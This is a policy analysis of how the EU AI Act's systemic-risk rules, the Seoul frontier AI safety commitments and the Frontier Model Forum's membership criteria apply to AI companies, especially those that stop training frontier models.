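Under the EU AI Act, a company's status depends on the models it supplies in Europe, whereas under the American tests it depends on the models it has trained. A developer could train the largest model in the world and never become a provider under the Act if it used the model only for experiments in the United States. A small laboratory becomes a provider by releasing a general-purpose model that people in Europe can download, even for free.

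The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is the sole enforcer of these rules and acts through its AI Office. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rules. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

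A company can be a provider even if it had another firm develop the model, gives the model away, or is based outside the EU. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Selling access over the internet counts, as does building the model into a chatbot or a phone app. The Commission also counts internal use when the model runs processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

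A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

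### A relative test and a fixed threshold

*Article 51*, reproduced on a European Commission page, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This is a relative test, though a different one from the Frontier Model Forum's.

The definition doesn't specify a date for comparing a model with "the most advanced models". In paragraph 38 of its guidelines, the European Commission says it expects the required level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve, and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities". On that reading, the test isn't tied to the models of 2024, when the Act became law, unlike the fixed test in the Senate's version of California's SB 1047.

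A model above the Act's fixed threshold of 10^25 operations receives the same classification, because the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities unless the provider proves otherwise.

The two tests will likely give the same result when a leading company finishes its best model. If the company then stops training, that model will eventually be well behind the frontier but still over the threshold.

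### How a model enters the class

The Commission expects a developer to estimate a model's total compute before a large training run begins, since the developer has to reserve its computing power well ahead of time. The estimate covers all compute that will contribute to the model's capabilities. If the developer generates 100 private practice examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, for failed experiments that only taught its researchers something, and for training a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns.

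The estimate has to be accurate only to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Developers that expect to stay below the threshold should therefore keep counting operations during training and throughout the model's life.

A developer whose estimate exceeds 10^25 operations must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. The deadline can therefore fall months before training ends. If a developer decides on 1 March to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, it has until 15 March to notify, even if the run starts in April and finishes in August. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the developer reached it.

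The guidelines contain no procedure for withdrawing a notification if the company then cancels the run, but a company with nothing else on the market probably doesn't need one. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, also says that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. California's law, by contrast, also counts unreleased models.

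A developer can try to rebut the presumption, but according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must present its arguments "with its notification". Because the model may not exist yet, the Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark scores as well as actual results. It also asks for details such as the model's architecture and the number of training examples. Safeguards don't help the developer's case, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to contain.

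The Commission then decides whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". It considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a company whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 operations should have an easier case than one whose model used 10^26. Before rejecting the company's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The company's systemic-risk duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when the company learns of the decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

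The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk even if its developer used far fewer than 10^25 operations to train it. It could do so for a small but capable model such as OpenAI's o1-mini. In a set of questions and answers, the Commission lists a model's capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. In a later set, it says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

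An independent scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to the Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, these alerts should make the office aware of models it might need to classify. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice, and can fine the provider for that failure.

### Duties that last as long as the model

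Under the Act, the provider's duties apply throughout a model's "lifecycle". In the Commission's interpretation, the lifecycle begins when the large pre-training run starts and includes all the provider's later development of that model. A model that the provider fine-tunes, trains with reinforcement learning or compresses still counts as the same model, whether this happens before or after release.

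A provider must therefore assess and reduce a model's systemic risks continuously throughout its "development, market availability, and use", and keep its documentation up to date over the same period. A company that stops training new models still has these duties for any model it continues to sell. The work may become lighter, since there is less to document when a model isn't changing, but new uses and attacks can still appear years after training ends.

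This broad idea of a model gives one advantage to a company that stops large new runs early. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, and the Commission applies that extension to such a model throughout its lifecycle. A company that kept improving a model from early 2025 would therefore have the extra time for the improved version too, while a rival that released a newly trained model in 2026 would have had to comply straight away.

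Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself and require a provider to recall a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments the EU adopted in July postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that they did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

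### Leaving the class once rivals have moved ahead

How a model entered the systemic-risk class determines whether its provider has a written way to get it out.

| How the model entered | When the duties start | Written way out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 | When the model meets the condition | Arguments that accompany the notification |
| Designation under the Annex XIII criteria | When the provider learns of the decision | Request for reassessment after six months |
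| Designation because the provider failed to notify | When the model met the condition | None |

A provider can ask for reassessment under Article 52(5) if the Commission designated its model under the criteria in Annex XIII. It has to wait six months after the designation and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. The Commission must take the request into account and "may decide to reassess", but it is not required to. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

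New reasons could include other companies' progress. A model that was exceptional when the Commission designated it might be ordinary two years later, and most of its users might have left. The provider would still have to show that the model no longer presents systemic risks under the Annex XIII criteria, which include reach.

Article 52 doesn't let a provider request reassessment of a model classified as having systemic risk because of its training compute. Article 52(5) covers only models designated "pursuant to paragraph 4", which concerns the Annex XIII criteria. The European Commission's filing instructions mention reassessment requests only under Article 52(5). The rebuttal procedure doesn't help either, because the provider must use it when notifying the Commission, and the Commission compares the model with competing models at that time.

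Suppose two companies have models with the same training compute and benchmark scores. The first notified the Commission in 2026, when those scores were among the best anywhere, and then stopped training. The second notifies in 2029, when the scores are unremarkable. The second company can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and if the Commission agrees, the company has no systemic-risk duties. The first company could only have argued this in 2026, when the argument would have failed.

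A company that still trains models can get a new decision by starting another large pre-training run, which begins a new lifecycle and brings a new notification. It could then retire the old model. A company that has stopped training can't do this, and fine-tuning the old model won't help, because the Commission regards the result as the same model.

The earlier company could argue that its model left the class without anyone's permission. Article 51 classifies a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, and the Commission maintains that the required level changes over time. A model that rivals have overtaken no longer matches the most advanced ones. The company could add that the presumption would hardly be rebuttable if a company could contest it only when its model was strongest. Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to keep a list of systemic-risk models "up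 to date", which suggests that models can leave the list as well as join it.

These arguments are reasonable, but the text of Article 52 weighs against them. It includes a reassessment procedure but limits it to designated models. It also allows a rebuttal only "exceptionally" and because of a model's own "specific characteristics", whereas being overtaken depends on other companies' models. An up-to-date list is useful even if no model ever leaves through a rebuttal, because the Commission has to add new models and may need to remove some when the threshold changes. The guidelines support the same reading. Under them, the Commission can reverse its acceptance of a provider's arguments and return the model to the class, but they describe no way to reverse a rejection.

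A court might still accept the argument, because the result for the two companies is hard to defend. Until a court does, a company that decides on its own that its model has left the class risks a fine of 3% of its turnover. It would be safer to make its case to the AI Office and keep complying while it waits for an answer, although the Office would have no deadline to respond.

### Moving the threshold

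The Commission could solve much of this problem by raising the compute threshold. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". A higher threshold would remove the presumption from older models without their providers having to apply. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, a halted company whose only model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train would probably leave the class, provided the model was no longer among the most advanced. A company whose model took 3 × 10^26 would stay in the class.

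An active frontier company has less to gain, because its next model is likely to exceed the new threshold wherever it is set. Companies whose models have stopped growing benefit most, along with smaller developers that are only now reaching 10^25 FLOP.

The second group is large. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), Bertuzzi, a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, described the threshold as a relic of 2023 and wrote that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that put a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and gave lower priority to work on the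 criteria for systemic risk.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold by December 2026. Its online copy of Article 51, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission also does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. Without the list, outsiders can't check which models are in the class, and a company whose model had dropped out would have no public record to cite.

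### Taking a model off the European market

Withdrawing a model is a more promising exit than waiting for rivals to pass it, though neither Article 52 nor the guidelines address withdrawal directly. On a literal reading, withdrawal changes nothing, because placing on the market means the *first* supply of a model, and a company can't undo that any more than a Californian developer can undo its training. But the duties attach to each model over its lifecycle, which the Commission describes as development, market availability and use, so they have nothing left to cover once a company has stopped all three. The Commission's power to order a recall also suggests that taking a model off the market is supposed to resolve the problem.

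The company would probably still be answerable for breaches that occurred before it withdrew the model. Whether the model had really been withdrawn would depend on how the company had supplied it.

- If customers reached the model only through the company's own servers, the company can switch off access and the supply ends.
- If the company published the model for download, or copied it onto customers' machines, others can go on using it after the company has removed its own copy. The guidelines don't settle how long the original provider's duties then last.
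- If the company closes its public service but keeps using the model to run something it sells in Europe, the Commission's example of internal use suggests that the model is still on the market.

A company can also withdraw from Europe alone. It would stop being a provider there while still selling the same model in the United States, where California's definition doesn't depend on sales. But under the guidelines, if an American firm builds the model into an app and offers the app in the EU, the original developer counts as the provider unless it has clearly excluded use on the EU market. If it has, the American firm becomes the provider instead.

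### Building on another company's model

A company that gives up its own training may turn to a rival's model, and the company can become a provider again by modifying it. Anyone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers the difference significant when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

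If a company that has halted training adopts an open model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, it can use up to 2 × 10^25 operations to adapt the model without becoming its provider. If it uses 3 × 10^25, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, because the presumption of high-impact capabilities also applies to the modified version. The company must then notify the Commission. Its duties on documentation, copyright and training data cover only the modification, but the Commission expects it to meet all the duties for systemic risk.

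If the company doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces that figure with the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, the company's limit would fall to a sixth of what it would be if the original figure were known.

The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large at present. Airbnb's fine-tuning of a Qwen model for customer service, the example that raised doubts about California's law, would almost certainly be far below the threshold. The rule applies only to companies that modify another provider's model, since a provider's changes to its own model are part of that model's lifecycle. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the Commission may look at who controls the model's parameters to decide whether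 the customer or the provider made the change.

### Invitations, signatures and seats

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act gives providers some formal role in developing the rules. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which detail how companies can meet the Act's duties. The AI Office "may invite all providers of general-purpose AI models", along with national authorities, to help draw up a code, according to the provision quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Civil society, industry, academia and others can support the process.

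The invitation is open to providers with or without systemic-risk models, so a company whose model falls behind its rivals remains eligible. But the AI Office doesn't have to invite providers, and they weren't the only participants in drafting the first code. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) also sought companies that build on others' models, rightsholders' organisations, academics and independent experts. Independent experts wrote the code, which was published in July 2025. A company that had left the market could have applied in one of these other roles.

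Signing the finished code is voluntary. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, while a company that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods and may face more requests for information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, any provider "or potential future provider" can sign, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. Providers with no systemic-risk model can sign the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and share any new text with signatories, who can decide whether to sign it.

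*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but also much smaller firms such as Pleias and Bria AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. The signatories are thus a different group from the companies at the frontier.

Signing also makes a company eligible to join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Membership is voluntary, and most signatories have joined, according to Werner's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (2026). The taskforce discusses how to apply the code and may comment on guidance documents, although the AI Office still holds its usual public consultations. The office must convene it at least once a year. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*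 reports that it held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. One subject was how information about the real-world use of models could help companies assess risk after release. A company that had stopped training but still had many customers would have as much to contribute on this subject as its rivals.

Of the roles under the Act, the taskforce seat comes closest to depending on a company's status as a provider, but the connection is indirect because the seat depends on signing the code. A company that stops training but keeps a general-purpose model on the EU market is still a provider and can remain a signatory. It is less clear whether a company that has withdrawn every model can stay a signatory. The FAQ mentions no procedure for removing a signatory that has ceased to be a provider, but the question could arise when the AI Office invites signatories to sign a revised code. The company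 could then describe itself as a potential future provider if it hadn't ruled out training or releasing another model.

Provider status doesn't entitle a company to a seat on either of the Act's two expert and advisory bodies. The Commission appoints the advisory forum from a range of stakeholders, including industry, small businesses, civil society and academia, and no developer has a reserved place. The scientific panel consists of individual experts who must be independent of AI providers, so people who work for an active provider can't join.

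Under the guidelines, one kind of access does come from training itself. The AI Office encourages "close informal cooperation" with providers while they train their models, particularly models with systemic risk. This cooperation gives a company regular contact with the officials who supervise it, at a stage when they have much to learn from each other. A company that stopped training models would have fewer occasions for this contact, although it could still speak to the same officials about the models it has on the market.

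## The Seoul commitments: a company defined by its signature

The Seoul commitments apply to the companies that signed them, while California and the EU define in law which companies their rules cover. The commitments have no compute threshold, revenue test or regulator.

The British and South Korean governments announced the first 16 signatories on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), calls them "the most significant AI technology companies around the world" but gives no criteria for choosing them. On 7 February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris, the British government added four more, again without publishing criteria. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

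Each signatory promised that by the Paris summit it would publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will measure and limit severe risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that tracks who has done so. The table lists all 20 signatories and what each had published by December 2025.

| Published by December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
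|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung Electronics | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on the user's own device.

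The list is a poor guide to which companies train the most capable models. DeepSeek, which business groups in California cited as a small company with risky models, isn't on it, and neither is Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. Nvidia is on it, though it is far better known for its chips than for its models.

### Signatories without a covered model

A company made the Seoul commitments by signing them, but the commitments apply only to frontier AI. The text that AGORA reproduces defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

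The EU's relative test uses nearly the same words as the Seoul commitments, but the Commission makes the final decision under the EU test, whereas each Seoul signatory judges its own models.

A company can remain a signatory to the Seoul commitments even when they cover none of its models. Suppose a signatory finishes a model in early 2026 that equals the best in the world, and then stops training. By 2028 its rivals have released much better ones. Without anyone deciding or announcing it, the company's model has stopped meeting the commitments' definition of a frontier model, so the company is still a signatory but its promises no longer apply to any of its models.

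Some signatories may never have had a covered model. Samsung's framework concerns models small enough to run on a phone or similar device, which are unlikely to match the best models running in data centres.

The relative test fits badly with the signatories' promise to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, because those thresholds need not move when rivals advance. If a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, yet by then the commitments might not cover it. The company's own framework could still apply, since companies are free to include older models in theirs.

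### Inflection AI, which signed after losing its staff

Inflection AI is the closest test of whether a company must stay at the frontier to stay on the list. It started in 2022, trained its own language model for a chatbot called Pi, and raised $1.3 billion in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI acquires automation startups BoostKPI and Jelled.ai* (2024).

In early March 2024, Inflection released a new model that it claimed approached the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Willison (2024), in *Inflection-2.5*, wrote that if the claim was true, the model was one of four that had just reached GPT-4's level.

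Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired most of the company. It announced the move on 19 March 2024, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, a decision by Britain's competition authority, the CMA. The CMA understood that Microsoft had hired "almost all of Inflection's team", as quoted in Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft's Inflection AI Staff Hiring*. The hires included the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and the chief scientist, Karén Simonyan. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg News' *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) reported that Inflection would license its technology to Microsoft and turn to business customers.

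The two governments announced Inflection's signature nine weeks after that. Inflection had already declined as a leading laboratory when it signed, because almost all the people who had built its best model worked for Microsoft, another signatory. The governments almost certainly knew this, since the move was public, and they listed Inflection anyway.

Inflection co-founder Reid Hoffman said in the governments' press release that the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework at the French summit. Inflection had still not published one ten months after that summit.

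Inflection meanwhile kept making models. In October 2024, *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise* (White, 2024) announced a system called Inflection 3.0, which Sean White, the new chief executive, was selling to businesses on price and performance. When Tech Brew (2025) later put it to him that he had described the company as no longer focused on building next-generation frontier models, he pointed to a new post from his chief technology officer.

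Inflection may have had a covered model when it signed, under a loose reading of "match" that includes models that only approached GPT-4. By the end of 2025, when GPT-4 was nearly three years old, Inflection probably had no covered model left, but its name was still on the list.

The case is a limited guide to what would happen to a company that halts training. Inflection changed course after losing its staff, not because of a decision about safety, and it never gave up training altogether. It also had much less to lose than a company that stops while leading the field. But the case shows that the governments neither required a signatory to be an active frontier developer nor removed one that fell behind.

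### When halting keeps the promise

The fourth of the eight numbered commitments covers when to stop. Signatories must set out what they will do if a model's risks reach the thresholds they have defined, and may continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk that low, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

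Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate. It must explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable risk.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. Halfway through a training run, tests show that the model has reached that threshold, and the company's engineers find that users can get round every safeguard they try. The company would then have to stop the run to keep the promise it made in Seoul. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, read the commitment this way when he welcomed the companies' undertaking to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe".

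The Seoul commitments are best read as covering models that a company expects to reach the frontier, including those still in training. If they excluded a half-trained model because it doesn't yet match the most advanced ones, the promise not to *develop* a model would be nearly meaningless. The first commitment also calls for risk assessments before and during training, as appropriate, which only makes sense if the commitments cover such models.

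How far the promise supports a halt depends on what the company stops.

- Stopping a single run because its model has crossed a threshold is the plainest case.
- Giving up all larger models would also fit, if the company had good reason to think that any larger model would cross a threshold it couldn't guard against.
- Ending all training goes further than the promise requires, since some new models would be too weak to pose such risks.
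- Withdrawing existing models fits if those models exceed a threshold, because the promise covers deployment as well as development.

A company might instead stop training because it has run out of money or wants the whole industry to slow down. The fourth commitment doesn't call for a halt for those reasons, but the company breaks no promise by halting.

One phrase in the commitments gives critics a weak argument against a company that halts training. Signatories affirm a list of best practices, the last of which is to develop and deploy frontier AI to help with the world's greatest challenges. A company that never trains another model might seem to be abandoning this aim. But a general aim at the end of a list can't override a specific promise not to build a model, and the company can also pursue the aim by deploying its existing models for as long as they count as frontier AI.

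A halt wouldn't immediately end the company's other promises. As long as its models still match the best, it has to keep monitoring their risks and investing in better ways to assess them. The seventh commitment requires signatories to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six, so a company that halted under the fourth would normally have to disclose the halt. It could withhold details that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the benefit to society.

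### Promises to governments, but no seat

Signatories of the Seoul commitments agree to share information too sensitive to publish with their home governments, as appropriate. "Home government" means the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, so Anthropic would share with the US government and Naver with the South Korean government. In return, the text does not commit any government to consult the companies, respond to them or invite them to meetings.

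This contact could still be useful to a company, since officials who advise it on its thresholds hear its views on which risks matter, and it hears theirs. But the exchanges are about a signatory's frontier models, so a company that halted training would have less and less to share as its models fell behind. The text would also give it no right to insist that the exchanges continue.

At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks from AI, as Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) describes. Signing the company commitments didn't make a company a party to this agreement, which left decisions on the shared thresholds to governments.

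Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

Hoffman evidently expected Inflection to take part in the French summit, and other signatories may have had similar expectations. But the text mentions the summit only as the deadline for publishing frameworks and doesn't promise signatories a place there.

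### How a company leaves the list

The text has no procedure for removing a signatory, no expiry date and no regular review of who belongs. It doesn't explain how a company could withdraw, though since the commitments are voluntary, a company could presumably announce that it no longer held to them.

As of June 2026, the update log on the UK government's page for the commitments had two entries, one for the original publication and one for the companies added in February 2025. The log shows no removals.

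The signatories that missed the deadline for a framework were the obvious candidates for removal. About a month after the Paris summit, METR listed seven without one, not counting IBM and Samsung. Nvidia published its framework later that year, which left six. If the governments didn't remove a company for failing to produce a framework, its main commitment, they are unlikely to remove one for halting a training run, which may be a way of keeping its commitments.

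### Paris and New Delhi

Apart from the four late additions, the list played little part in the later summits. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces the series from its start at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. It describes the Paris summit's main statement as an agreement among governments about sustainability, human rights and inclusion, which neither Britain nor the United States signed. It describes no new company safety commitments from Paris.

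At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies signed a new set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names 11:

- seven companies that had also signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- four Indian developers: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket

Like the Seoul commitments, the new ones don't seem to have required signatories to have a frontier model, despite their name. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) summarises the Indian ministry's account, which distinguishes the global frontier companies from the "India-based innovators" who signed with them.

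The signatories promised that by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, they would publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their AI systems. They also promised to improve how they test those systems in under-represented languages and cultures.

Neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities or when to stop. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that delegates had spoken urgently in the corridors about risks such as loss of control, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

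The New Delhi commitments neither repeal the Seoul ones nor replace the Seoul signatories with a smaller group. A company that signed both has two sets of promises, and halting training would affect them differently. If it stops training but keeps its customers, it can still publish data on how they use its models and test those models in Tamil or Swahili, even after the models have fallen too far behind for the Seoul text to cover them. If it also withdraws its models, it has no new usage to report.

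Companies also had other ways to reach leaders in New Delhi. Prime Minister Modi chaired a roundtable for chief executives on the day the companies announced their commitments, and he met technology bosses separately. The Asia Group reports that these discussions were about investment, joint research and supply chains. A company's customers, data centres and money would have mattered more in them than its place on the 2024 list.

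## The Frontier Model Forum: membership judged against a moving frontier

The Seoul signatories stayed on their list whether or not their models kept up. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter, at least on paper, because a company must show that it can build or run frontier models before it can join. Members get a seat on the board, confidential safety information from their rivals and a part in the Forum's advice to governments. The Forum is a private association, so membership is not a government role, but of the instruments discussed so far it comes closest to making a formal role depend on being at the frontier.

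### From the record-holder to anyone less than a year behind

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. The launch announcement, published by Anthropic and in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed such models, were strongly committed to safety and were willing to contribute to joint work.

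Read literally, that definition excludes every model already built, because an existing model can't be more capable than the most capable existing model. The sensible reading compares a new model with those that came before it. Even then, only a company that had just built the most capable model yet would have a frontier model, and the four founders could not all hold that lead at once. The text also did not specify whether a model kept its status after a rival surpassed it.

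The Forum had replaced this definition by September 2024, probably during its first financial year, which ended in June 2024. In its tax return for that year, republished on the site Siviq, the Forum reported that it had established new membership criteria and an application process.

| | July 2023 | Present rule |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | Exceeds the most advanced existing models | Outperforms all other models widely deployed for at least 12 months |
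| A member | Develops *and* deploys frontier models | Has the expertise and resources to develop *or* deploy them at scale |
| Safety | Strong commitment | Public acknowledgement of risks, published guidelines, review processes, support for research |
| Contribution | Willing to take part | Takes part in workshops and pays for at least three years |

The Frontier Model Forum says it made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations able to contribute can join. A company with the fourth-best model in the world would have failed the 2023 test, but it passes the present one if its model beats everything that was in wide use a year ago.

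Under California's SB 53, a company's status depends on what it has trained, whereas the Frontier Model Forum asks for evidence that a company can develop *or* deploy frontier models, according to its *Membership* page. A cloud company that ran another firm's frontier model for millions of customers could arguably qualify through deployment alone. The page's introduction refers to members able to develop *and* deploy frontier systems, but the membership criterion is more specific.

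An ability test also gets harder to pass over time. If the computation used to train leading models keeps growing about fourfold a year, a company that has the resources to train a frontier model one year may lack them two years later if its computing cluster stays the same size.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, and its *Publications* page recorded no later arrivals or departures as of 10 September 2026. In June 2026, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, listed six members in testimony to a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments, is not a member.

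### When a model stops qualifying

Suppose a company has the best model in the world and a rival then releases a better one. Under the present definition, the company's model remains a frontier model for a year, because the comparison includes only models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. After that, the rival's model enters the comparison, and the company's model loses its frontier status because it doesn't outperform the rival's.

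A model therefore stops qualifying twelve months after the first wide deployment of another model that is at least as good. A tie ends its status because the older model has to outperform the newer one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which can serve as a proxy for the Forum's judgement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March 2025, scored 144.9. OpenAI's o4-mini passed it 22 days later, on 16 April 2025, with 146.5. If a model counts as widely deployed from the day of its release, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model until 16 April 2026, almost 13 months after it came out. On a strict reading of the 2023 wording, it would have lost that status when o4-mini was released.

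Google lost nothing in April 2026 because it had newer models by then. Meserole listed Gemini 3.1 among the leading models at the start of that year. The date would have mattered only to a company without newer models.

How long a model qualifies depends on when a better one appears:

- If a model leads for five months before another passes it, it qualifies for 17 months.
- If it comes out four months after a better one, it qualifies for eight months.
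- If it comes out more than a year after a better one, it never qualifies.

The better model can come from anyone, including a company outside the Forum, but it has to be widely deployed. Meserole described programmes in which Anthropic and OpenAI give trusted security specialists access to advanced cyber capabilities. A model available only to such a group would presumably not count as widely deployed, so its release would not start the twelve months. Older models would then keep their status for longer, even though people in the industry knew a better one existed. The model being judged doesn't have to be deployed at all, so a company could qualify with one it used only internally.

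The rule would also give an odd result if every company stopped releasing models on the same day. Within a year, the best model would have been in wide use for twelve months and no other model would outperform it, so it would be the only frontier model until the pause ended. If different models led on different tests, and the Forum required a win on every test, there would be no frontier models.

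### No single yardstick

The Gemini 2.5 Pro example gives an exact date only because it uses a single index. The Forum instead compares models on "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments", without specifying which ones, how many a model has to lead, or how much each should count.

The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini was 1.6 points, and a different mix of tests might have reversed it. A model might also outperform every year-old model at coding but trail one of them at mathematics. It would fail if it had to lead on every test, but might qualify if the Forum averaged the scores. Because the Forum's definition uses the word "or", a model could also fall behind on ordinary benchmarks and still qualify through its skill at, say, cyberattacks.

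A benchmark also can't show that a new model is better once an earlier model has a perfect score. According to Meserole, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of how well a model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. If the Forum relied on CyBench alone, no new model, however capable, could qualify once Mythos had been in wide use for a year. The Forum would have to keep replacing its tests with harder ones, and each replacement could change which models pass.

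Meserole's testimony also suggests roughly how far a frontier model can trail the leaders. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, the best models scored about 60% at the start of 2025. A year later, Gemini 3.1, Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 all scored around 80%. On that test alone, a model released in early 2026 would have needed to beat about 60%, some 20 points below the leaders. The three leaders' scores were too close to show which model was best, so the 2023 definition would have been hard to apply to them.

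This vagueness does little harm while every member is clearly near the frontier. It would matter if a company's eligibility were disputed, and the Forum would have to judge the dispute. Its published criteria don't specify who would decide or whether the company could appeal, and the people who oversee the Forum work for the company's competitors.

### What else a member has to show

Having the technical ability is only one of the requirements. A member must also:

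- publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them
- give evidence that it reviews the safety of frontier models throughout their lifecycle, and that a review may delay or suspend a model's deployment
- give evidence that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of the models' effects on society
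- commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and to funding its safety work for at least three years

A company that denied that frontier AI was dangerous would therefore be ineligible even if it had the best model in the world.

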